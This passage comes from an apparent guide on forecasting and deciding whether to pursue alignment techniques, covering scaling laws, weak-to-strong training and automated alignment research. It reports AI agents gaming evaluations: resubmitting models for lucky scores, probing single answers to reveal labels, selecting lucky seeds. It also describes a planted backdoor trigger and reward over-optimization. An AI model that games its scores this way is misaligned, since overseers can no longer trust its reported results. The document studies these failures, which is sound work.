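A technique can also fall behind because it becomes too expensive. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes measuring the effort needed to hold each kind of risk at a fixed level:

B(N) = aN^α

Here N is the size of the model, a sets the overall amount of effort, and α sets how fast that effort grows. Canale compares this effort with a budget that grows in proportion to N.

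If a model becomes a hundred times larger, so does the budget. The required effort grows only about 16 times if α is 0.6, but about 251 times if α is 1.2. A developer who started by spending 10% of the budget on this risk would then need to spend 1.6% in the first case and 25% in the second.

The break-even value of α is 1 only if the budget grows in proportion to N. If a developer uses a fixed share of training computation for safety, and increases model size and training text at the same rate, the budget grows as N², which is enough even for an α of 1.2. If the technique depends on a fixed number of expert reviewers, the budget does not grow, and with any α above zero the technique will eventually need more review than they can provide.

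Canale estimated α in two studies and published the analysis plans beforehand. One reanalysed existing data on defending text classifiers against attacks. The other was a pilot that trained open Qwen2.5 models on corrective examples until their rate of bad answers fell to a set target. In both studies, effort means computation.

| Risk | Model sizes | α, with 95% interval | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
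| Attacks on classifiers | 7.6 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78) | Grows more slowly than the budget |
| False answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 (−0.39 to 0.22) | Grows more slowly than the budget |
| Risky stated preferences, such as seeking power | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.60) | Grows more slowly than the budget |
| Sycophancy | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89, or 0.83 (0.62 to 1.05) with two extra runs | Undetermined |
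| A planted hidden behaviour | 0.5 to 14 billion | No estimate when the trigger was unknown | Undetermined |

The sycophancy results show that a problem can become more common without becoming harder to fix. Before correction, the smallest model agreed with the user's stated view 61% of the time and the largest 96%. Yet the largest models did not generally need more corrective examples than the small ones.

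The result for false answers is weaker than it looks because the largest model had much less to correct. It started with an error rate of 12%, compared with 53% for the smallest, and the target was 10%. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's error rate, α rose to 0.57, but the interval was too wide to support a conclusion.

The hidden behaviour was a fixed hostile reply to any prompt that contained a trigger. When Canale included the trigger in the corrective training, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every model size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. This may partly reflect the set-up, because the corrective training could counteract the weights that held the behaviour but could not change them. Still, it suggests that the amount of training data needed to fix known failures may be a poor guide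 to the amount needed to fix unknown ones.

This is a single-author pilot, and Canale makes no claim about today's leading models. Canale used one training method per risk and questions with two possible answers, and did not count the resources needed to find the failures. A repeat on Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters led to the same conclusions about false answers and risky preferences, although the one about preferences depended heavily on the smallest model.

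### Why small models can make the problem look cheaper

Canale also proves that if a problem mixes several kinds of failure, each following its own power law, a single power law fitted to small models will underestimate the effort that larger models need. The easy kinds dominate at first, but the fastest-growing kind eventually makes up most of the total.

Suppose fixing ordinary mistakes takes 90 hours of computing time for the smallest model, and fixing deceptive arguments takes 10 hours. The time for ordinary mistakes grows with α = 0.5, and the time for deceptive arguments grows with α = 1.2. The budget starts at 1,000 hours and grows in proportion to model size.

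| Size relative to the smallest | Ordinary mistakes | Deceptive arguments | Total hours | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 10 | 285 | 158 | 443 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 900 | 2,512 | 3,412 | 3.4% |
| 1,000 | 2,846 | 39,811 | 42,657 | 4.3% |

A power law fitted to the first two totals has an α of about 0.65. It predicts about 8,700 hours for the largest model, roughly a fifth of the true figure. The share of the budget also falls over the first three sizes, so a team that stopped there would think the problem was getting steadily more manageable.

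The pilot shows signs of this. For risky preferences, α was 0.48 over the whole range and 0.71 for models of 3 billion parameters or more. A curved fit put it at about 0.99 for the largest model, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33. Effort for the largest models may therefore be growing about as fast as the budget. Small models can also mislead in the other direction, if some kinds of failure level off or disappear as models grow.

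### When attackers get more computation too

Canale's figure for classifiers assumes an attack of fixed strength. It is based on data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024). Howe and colleagues also studied what happens when the attacker can use more compute.

The study tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. The attacks searched for extra text that would make a model change a correct answer. Without special defences, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, the same attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about fifty times smaller.

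Adversarial training on attacked text worked at every model size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of protection, although each example took more computation. They also resisted attacks better when the attacker moved the extra text slightly, but no model resisted well when the text was at the start of the prompt.

The attackers still had the advantage. When the defender doubled the computation used for adversarial training, an attacker needed less than twice as much computation to keep the same success rate, so attacks succeeded more often if both sides doubled their computation. This advantage shrank as models grew. If that continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more computation than defending it, but none of the models tested was that large.

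So the same data look encouraging if the attack stays fixed and discouraging if it grows with the defence. The checker team should assume a fixed attack only if the errors are unintentional. If the writing model is trying to get errors past the checker, the team also needs to measure how the miss rate changes as the writer gets more attempts.

### When training pushes too hard on a score

Oversight can get worse even if neither the language model nor the reward model grows. In feedback training, the reward model only approximates what people want, so after enough training the language model starts to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers call this reward over-optimization.

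*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested what happens when a language model is optimised against an imperfect reward model. The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models' scores. Those scores kept rising, while the true quality rose at first and then fell.

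One way to optimise is to generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in true quality, R, followed a simple curve:

R = d(u − vd)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's original behaviour. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant u sets how fast quality rises at first, and v sets how fast exploitation cancels the gain. Quality peaks at d = u/(2v), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it predicted results well for selections from up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

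Larger reward models and more training data both allowed higher peaks. Using a larger language model did not noticeably worsen the exploitation, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. But that compares only two sizes, both small by today's standards.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that training allows, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

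√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million, and raises the gain by only about 41%. The formula closely fitted the team's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

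This is a slow way to improve the reward model if people make the comparisons, so the reward model has to get better in some other way, such as debate, which delayed this kind of exploitation in the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues. The checker team has the same problem if anyone uses its checker to train the writing model. The writer will learn to make the errors the checker misses, and the checker's miss rate on planted errors will no longer show how often it misses the writer's real errors.

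### Do models get safer as they grow?

If larger models were reliably safer, the problem might shrink by itself, but evidence from 2026 is mixed. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. Within the families they compared, overall scores rose until about 4 billion parameters and then nearly levelled off. In the Qwen3.5 family, the score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then gained about three more points by 27 billion. Above 4 billion parameters, how developers had trained a model mattered more than its size.

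*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent relation between model size and resistance to attacks in 32 open models. Larger models were more vulnerable in most families but less vulnerable in Google's Gemma family.

Larger models may also change more when training goes wrong. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 13 models on insecure code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics. Behavior generally worsened more in larger models and hardly changed in the smallest, though most of this trend came from models above 200 billion parameters.

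*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar trend in Qwen3 models that learned repeatedly from their own outputs. Misaligned behaviour increased more in larger models, throughout the range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. However, the smaller models already complied with harmful requests more often before this training, so they had less room to get worse.

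Differences in tuning can also be mistaken for an effect of model size. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a technique for reducing misalignment. The technique did not work consistently at 30 billion parameters, worked at 120 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion. The researchers had tuned its settings only on the 120-billion-parameter model, so better tuning might have helped at the other two sizes.

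These results measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A larger model can behave better on average and still change more after bad training. The checker team therefore has to measure how the errors it cares about change with the size of the writer, rather than take a general safety trend from this work for its forecast.

### Setting a target that moves

The team's target so far has been a miss rate of 30% on a fixed set of planted errors. To allow for a growing writer, it can test checkers of several sizes on documents by writers of several sizes. Suppose it gets these miss rates:

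| | Errors by a 1-billion writer | Errors by a 10-billion writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1-billion checker | 60% | 72% |
| 10-billion checker | 46% | 58% |

The larger checker cuts the miss rate on the smaller writer's errors by 14 points. But if the writer grows as well, the miss rate falls only from 60% to 58%. At two points per tenfold increase in size, reaching 30% would take 14 more such increases, which is infeasible without a change in method. If the checker has to stay ten times smaller than the writer to keep costs down, the miss rate is 72%.

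The miss rate also leaves out how many errors the writer makes. If k is the number of serious errors per thousand documents and m is the share that the checker misses, then

errors that get through = k × m

Suppose the smaller writer makes 100 serious errors per thousand documents and the larger one makes 50. With a checker the same size as the writer, the number of errors that get through falls from 60 to 29, although the miss rate barely changes. That is progress if the two writers' documents are equally important. If people trust the larger writer with more important work, each error that gets through may do more damage, and the limit should be lower.

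A good target therefore specifies the writer, how many errors may get through, how much checking may cost and any pressure on the writer to fool the checker. The team might write: "When we deploy the next writing model, at most 10 serious errors per thousand documents may get through, and checking may cost at most 5% as much as writing. Both limits must still hold after the writer has trained against the checker." The team should update the figures whenever its forecast for the writer changes and compare the checker's curve with the target for the same date.

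## Estimating what more research effort would buy

The checker gains two points per tenfold increase in size, which is too slow to reach its target through scale, so the team needs to know how much a better method could gain. It can estimate this by keeping the models the same size and plotting performance against hours of research or the number of ideas tried. Few alignment techniques have a record like this. Weak-to-strong training has one of the best, because people worked on it for more than two years before AI agents took it up.

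### Measuring weak-to-strong training

The weak supervisor stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than they are. The student, a more capable model trained on the supervisor's labels, could copy the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers hope the student already learned to do the task in pretraining, so that even faulty labels are enough to show it which task people want.

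The standard test comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI. Collin Burns had earlier led the work on contrast-consistent search (CCS). Researchers train the supervisor on correct labels and measure its accuracy, then train the student on the supervisor's labels. Finally, they train another copy of the student on correct labels to see the best it can do. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

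PGR = (student − supervisor) / (best − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor labels 60% of documents correctly, and the student reaches 72% when trained on the supervisor's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels. Training on the supervisor's labels recovers 12 points of the 30-point gap, so the PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

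PGR can be misleading when the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the student's best possible accuracy is small. If the supervisor gets 86% and the student's best is 90%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.25, and chance could easily account for that. A high PGR also doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because the student's best may itself be poor.

Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. PGR was close to zero on chess puzzles with the weakest supervisors. It was only about 0.1 on predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to how developers train chatbots.

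Simple changes to the training helped, but each task needed a different one. For the language tasks, the researchers mixed the student's own opinion into the labels:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's current answer

With α set to 0.5, if the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student currently predicts that it is true, the target becomes 65%. This lets a confident student's prediction override the supervisor's label. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this method raised the typical PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

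Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size helped on chess, but did little for the language tasks and nothing for the ChatGPT task. On the ChatGPT task, first training the student to predict the text of the conversations added 0.1 to 0.2. A team that tried only one of these changes would have formed a very different estimate of what effort could achieve depending on which task it chose.

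The research group EleutherAI later had less success with an 8-billion-parameter student and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. It tried several training objectives, filtered out suspicious labels, and had the student relabel its own training data. Only mixing in the student's opinion showed any sign of helping consistently, doing better on 16 of 21 datasets, but this result was not statistically significant. The group suggested that ordinary weak-to-strong training might already bring out nearly everything the student knew about these tasks. If so, better methods could add little on them, though the group also warned that its negative results might not apply to larger models.

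### What AI agents found in five days

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a much larger effort, which Wen, Qiu and colleagues detail in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

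Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each got a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared code and results. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

The two researchers' week would have cost about $17,000 if they worked eight hours a day at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human experts. The agents therefore got a much better result for roughly the same money. However, the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

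Without the starting suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a PGR almost three times the human baseline's, well short of 0.97. A fixed workflow of proposing, planning and coding also hurt their progress, because it kept them from running a quick test of an uncertain idea before committing to it.

One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, trained a CCS probe on the student's activations and relied more on examples where the probe agreed with the supervisor's label. CCS had stalled partly because its objective doesn't single out truth, but the supervisor's labels presumably supplied some of the missing information here.

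### The technique or the test

The agents showed that 0.23 was not a ceiling for these two models on this task, but the results on other tasks show that weak-to-strong training is not close to solved.

Wen and colleagues tested the agents' two best methods on datasets the agents had not worked on, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 at judging mathematics solutions and 0.47 at judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best method had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics, but its PGR on code was negative. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

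A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, produced a gain of 0.5 points, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues report that it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may still be untested at that scale. The tested method needs the student to have fairly clear preferences between answers before training, and Sonnet 4's were too weak. The researchers suspect that a better way of asking for those preferences would help.

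The agents could also raise their scores without finding a better method. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test data. In one extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model with different random seeds, kept the one that happened to score highest, and used it to train the next generation. Agents also changed one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On the coding task, they ignored the supervisor and ran the code to find out whether it worked. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but none of the researchers had predicted them.

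The PGR of 0.97 on the chat test is probably somewhat too high, but luck on that test can't explain the PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. More research effort clearly removed a bottleneck for small models. The 0.47 on code is a better guide to what a team should expect on a new task, and production models have not yet shown a gain to extrapolate from.

### Ten alignment failures

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues tested automated research on a wider range of problems. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They had three to five benchmarks to improve. The score on each was the share of headroom closed:

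(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The researchers combined these with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if any benchmark showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or skill at following instructions.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner give the results for each failure in the first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version dropped "reliably" from the title and added "well-characterized".

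| Failure | Methods tried | Headroom closed | Size of the larger model used to test transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 163 | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 151 | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | 152 | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 170 | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 209 | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | 162 | 41% | 4.7 times |
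| Hallucination | 200 | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 188 | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | 221 | 26% | 2 times |

The agents tried the most methods on sycophancy but made the least progress on it, so the limit may be something other than the number of ideas.

For all ten failures, the top method improved results on the benchmarks the agents had optimised and also on one they never saw. The researchers then used that unseen benchmark to pick one method per failure, and tested those methods on the larger model and in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements mostly held up. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the result did not generalise, which is a good reason to give automated researchers several.

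Twenty-eight alignment researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate experiment, agents that began from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

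The study also included a trial on a production model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Its best dataset, of about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is more encouraging than that of the Sonnet 4 trial, perhaps because the agent worked directly on the large model and did not have to transfer a method. But the same kind of audit guided the work and measured the result, and it covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning, which had erased most of the benefit of OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AI.

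### The best of many ideas

Both studies report the best result from many attempts, and some of that result is luck. Suppose the measured gains from different ideas are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation s. The best gain will then be, on average, m × s above the mean, where m is 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. Going from 10 ideas to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73 and takes ten times as many new ideas.

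Each measured gain is a real gain plus noise from things like the choice of test documents and the random seed. Picking the highest score selects for both. If r is the share of the variance that comes from real differences between ideas, then on average

real gain of the winner = mean + r × m × s

Suppose the average idea doesn't change the checker's miss rate, measured improvements have a standard deviation of 4 points, and half of that variance is noise.

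| Ideas tried | Best measured improvement | Real improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 | 13.0 points | 6.5 points |

Even on the original planted errors, the team needs to cut its miss rate by 16 percentage points, from 46% to 30%. A thousand ideas would achieve less than half of that cut, though the team would expect them to achieve most of it if it took the measured figures at face value.

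Repeated tests reduce this problem. In this example, testing 25 ideas four times each gives a real gain of about 5 points, the same as testing 100 ideas once, as long as each test uses new documents and a new seed. The winner's average score then overstates its real gain by about 1.2 points instead of 5.

The number of attempts also helps explain why the agents beat the 28 researchers. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, while people proposed about four. The best of 150 typically scores about 2.65 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.03. So even if the agents' ideas were no better on average, their best would typically score about 1.6 standard deviations higher.

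Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such attempt reached the top three for its alignment failure.

Real research can do better than the formula predicts because people and agents build on what has already worked, so later ideas are better on average. In one test on sycophancy, the agents closed 23.3% of the headroom when they could read each other's results and 17.1% when they couldn't, though this compares only two runs.

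Research can also become less productive over time, because the easiest good ideas run out. In 2020, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared the rate of progress in several fields with the number of researchers in each. Keeping computer chips improving at their usual rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, progress per researcher halved about every 13 years. A team that extrapolates from its first few months should therefore expect later gains to take more work, though each hour of that work may become much cheaper.

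### When attempts become cheap

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model proposed experiments, a separate coding agent implemented them, and the model interpreted the results. Human experts worked under the same conditions, with up to 40 hours of computing time on one chip, and the best human attempt at each problem was the baseline.

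Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, meaning it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. The uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

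One expert attempt costs about as much as 32 attempts by Opus 5.5. Suppose the expert's idea has a 30% chance of working and each of Opus 5.5's ideas has a 5% chance. If the ideas are independent, there is about an 81% chance that at least one of the 32 will work. It then makes sense to try ideas that would be a poor use of a person's time, as long as the team can recognise which ones worked.

Agents need help telling real improvements from noise. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed, so a team that uses agents should require repeat runs.

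It is less clear whether agents can find a new idea that would get around a ceiling. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions by originality, and none contained a major component new to the research literature. But none of the human experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not have required one.

### Where success is hard to measure

On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn also hid the scoring method from the models and gave them no scores while they worked. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts could see their scores, so the models might compare better with people who could not.

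Even there, the researchers had a reliable score for judging the final result. Much alignment research, including choosing what to work on, has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate research proposals and kept 92 pairs with strong agreement on which proposal was better. It estimates that another human researcher would agree with these choices 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with 92 pairs.

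A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that proposal quality and a judge's ratings both follow normal distributions, and that the human choices are correct. If ρ is the correlation between the ratings and true quality, then

probability of choosing the better of two proposals = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

This gives a correlation of about 0.75 for people and 0.31 for Fable 5. The expected quality of the chosen proposal is ρ × m standard deviations above the mean. A person choosing from 10 proposals would gain about 1.2 standard deviations, while the model choosing from 1,000 would gain about 1.0. These figures are only illustrative, because human choices are not always correct and pairs with less agreement would be harder for both. Still, having a hundred times as many proposals may not make up for choosing between them much less accurately.

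Anthropic suggests that enough experiments might make up for an agent's poor research judgment. That seems to have worked for weak-to-strong training, where every attempt got a score. Anthropic also expects that evaluation, not the supply of ideas, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

One way to score harder kinds of research is to use finished projects. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* proposes giving agents the notes and code from part of such a project and comparing how they continue it with what the human researchers did. It also suggests having non-experts work with agents on problems that researchers solved after the model's training cutoff, so the answer is known but the model can't have memorised it.

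Some failures are measurable but slow to appear. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of methods because each took only half an hour to train. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked for days, each test also takes days, and detecting the failure reliably may take many tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

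The checker team can give agents a clear score for finding honest mistakes, so it could test hundreds of changes within days and set some documents aside for a final check. If the checker has to catch errors that a capable model is trying to hide, the agents can only practise on stand-ins for those errors. The team should then expect much less improvement from the same number of attempts, even if the agents' scores rise just as fast.

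## Deciding to continue, test, wait or stop

The checker team now has a starting probability, several fitted curves and a rough idea of what more research could gain. It still has to decide whether to continue, and for how long. Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of decision since the 1960s, mostly in relation to theories, but much of what they wrote applies to techniques too.

### Rates of progress and time limits

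In 1977 Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, and pursuing it, which means working on it. According to *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025), Laudan thought scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most, and the most important, problems, but should choose what to work on by how fast each approach is solving problems. He thought it was always rational to pursue the approach with the highest rate of progress, even if a rival had solved more so far. Otherwise it would be hard to explain why anyone works on new ideas, which nearly always start out behind.

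By this rule, the checker can be worse than the baseline and still deserve more work if it is improving faster. But the rule leaves out cost, and the rate of improvement depends on what the team counts as progress. For example, a team that counted lower reconstruction error as progress would have put more people on sparse autoencoders.

Imre Lakatos judged theories in series, which he called research programmes. The theories in a programme share a core, which scientists protect by changing their other assumptions when a prediction fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, Lakatos called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something new and some of these predictions come true. Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to correctly predict when and where a comet would return. A programme is degenerating if its new versions predict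 nothing new, or if their new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, whose supporters, he argued, explained away each failed prediction.

The checker team can apply this to its own excuses. Suppose the checker does badly and the team blames the length of the documents. If the team is right, the checker should do well on short documents, which is easy to test. If it does, the team has evidence that length was the problem. If it doesn't, and the team next blames the prompt and then the answer format, the work is degenerating in Lakatos's sense. The team can guard against this by writing down a new prediction beside every explanation of a failure.

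Lakatos accepted that a degenerating research programme can recover, so he wanted people to judge programmes only in the long run. Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist*, replied that this standard has no practical force without a time limit, because an apparent decline may be the start of a much longer advance. But whatever the limit, he argued, one can still ask, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" The wait can last centuries. In 1543 Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun, which implied that the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly during the year, but nobody detected this shift until 1838.

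Lakatos answered that he was offering a way to judge research programmes, not advice about what to do with them. He said scientists could stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its failures. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the problem as still open.

A budget gives a team a practical answer to Feyerabend's question of why it shouldn't wait a little longer. Its people could spend the next month on something else. Researchers on Google DeepMind's interpretability team aim to limit curiosity-driven exploration to two weeks, then look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they move on to another approach or project. The team says other researchers may need a different limit.

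Laudan's distinction makes stopping easier, because a team can stop pursuing a technique without concluding that it doesn't work, as Google DeepMind did with sparse autoencoders.

A budget or review date doesn't show that the chosen date is the right one, because a technique doesn't mature faster when a grant is about to end. A two-year limit would have ended work on neural networks many times between 1958 and 2012. With a longer limit, a team keeps more of the late successes but also funds more failures, so it has to weigh the two. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, trace this approach to the philosopher Charles Peirce and compare choosing research to investing under uncertainty. They think the weighing usually depends on expert judgement and can't be reduced to a formula. That is probably true of comparing theories in physics, but a team with one technique, one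 target and a possible test can rely more on arithmetic.

### What a test is worth

Suppose that finishing the checker would take 10 months of the team's time and that a working checker would be worth 20 months of it. The team puts the chance of success at 0.4. These numbers, and those for the test below, are illustrative.

value of continuing now = 0.4 × 20 − 10 = −2

Stopping is worth 0, so the team should stop if it has to decide on this information alone.

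Suppose the team can run a test that costs 1. The test is positive in 90% of cases where the checker would succeed and in 10% of cases where the checker would fail. The team plans to continue if the result is positive and stop if it is negative.

probability of a positive result = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

chance of success after a positive result = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

Continuing after a positive result is worth about 7.1. The test is positive 42% of the time, so the average is 3, or 2 after subtracting the 1 spent on the test. The project is therefore worth starting after all, because the test lets the team avoid spending 10 in most of the cases where the checker would fail.

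The value of information is how much the test raises the team's expected profit, before subtracting the test's cost. Here it is 3, so the team should pay up to 3 for this test. Even a test that was never wrong would be worth only 4, because the team would make a profit of 10 in 40% of cases and lose nothing in the rest.

The same test may not help a more confident team. If the starting chance of success is 0.9, continuing at once is worth 8 and testing first is worth 7. A negative result would lower the chance to 0.5, where continuing and stopping are equally good. Neither result would give the team a reason to stop, so testing would lose 1 in value without improving the decision.

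| Starting chance | Continue now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | −8.2 | −1 | Stop |
| 0.3 | −4 | 2 − 1 = 1 | Test |
| 0.4 | −2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | Test |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 − 1 = 3 | Test |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Continue |

With these costs, the test is worth running if the starting chance is between 0.2 and 0.8. The team's estimates from past cases are 0.09, 0.3 and 0.5, depending on the reference class. The team should run the test at either 0.3 or 0.5, so it doesn't need to settle which of those is right. But a starting chance of 0.09 would change the decision, because even a positive result would raise it to only 0.47, which is too low to justify continuing.

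The value of a test also depends on its accuracy. A test of the 100-billion-parameter checker on 400 documents would pick the wrong one of the two main fitted curves about 20% of the time. If the test in this example had that error rate, its information would be worth 2 at a starting chance of 0.4. With 2,300 documents, the error rate would be about 2% and the information would be worth 3.8. The extra documents are therefore worth adding if they cost less than 1.8.

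The team should also try other plausible inputs. If a working checker were worth 15 instead of 20, the plan to test first would be worth only 0.2, and a small delay could eliminate that gain. Because the result is so sensitive to the value of a working checker, the team should estimate that figure more carefully.

The calculation counts only benefits to this one decision. Duerr and Fischer describe how physicists argued for the Large Hadron Collider, expecting to learn a great deal whether or not it found the Higgs boson. An alignment test can have this value too, if a clear failure would save other teams from trying the same thing. Fischer also counts new experimental methods and the training of researchers as gains. A team can reasonably include these, but it should write down their value before the test, when it has less reason to exaggerate.

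### Choosing among many versions

The team may have dozens of versions of its checker, too many to study one by one. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2015) recommends successive halving for a similar problem, choosing the settings for training a model. This method gives every candidate an equal share of resources, measures them all, drops the worst half and repeats until one remains.

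For example, the team could give eight versions one week of work each, keep the best four for two more weeks each, and keep the best two of those for four more weeks each. Each round takes eight weeks of work, so the total is 24. Giving all eight versions the full seven weeks would take 56.

Successive halving may drop a version that would have improved later. Suppose one version catches 30% of errors after a week and never gets past 35%, while another catches 20% after a week and would reach 50% after seven weeks. The method will probably drop the better one in the first round. As *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) points out, successive halving uses only each candidate's latest score and ignores the shape of its curve, whereas Laudan would have considered how fast it was improving.

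Predicting where each curve will end up seems a natural fix for this. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*, using networks that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. They trained 512 networks of each of three types, then simulated successive halving on random groups of 256. They ranked the networks by current performance in one version and by a statistical forecast of final performance in another.

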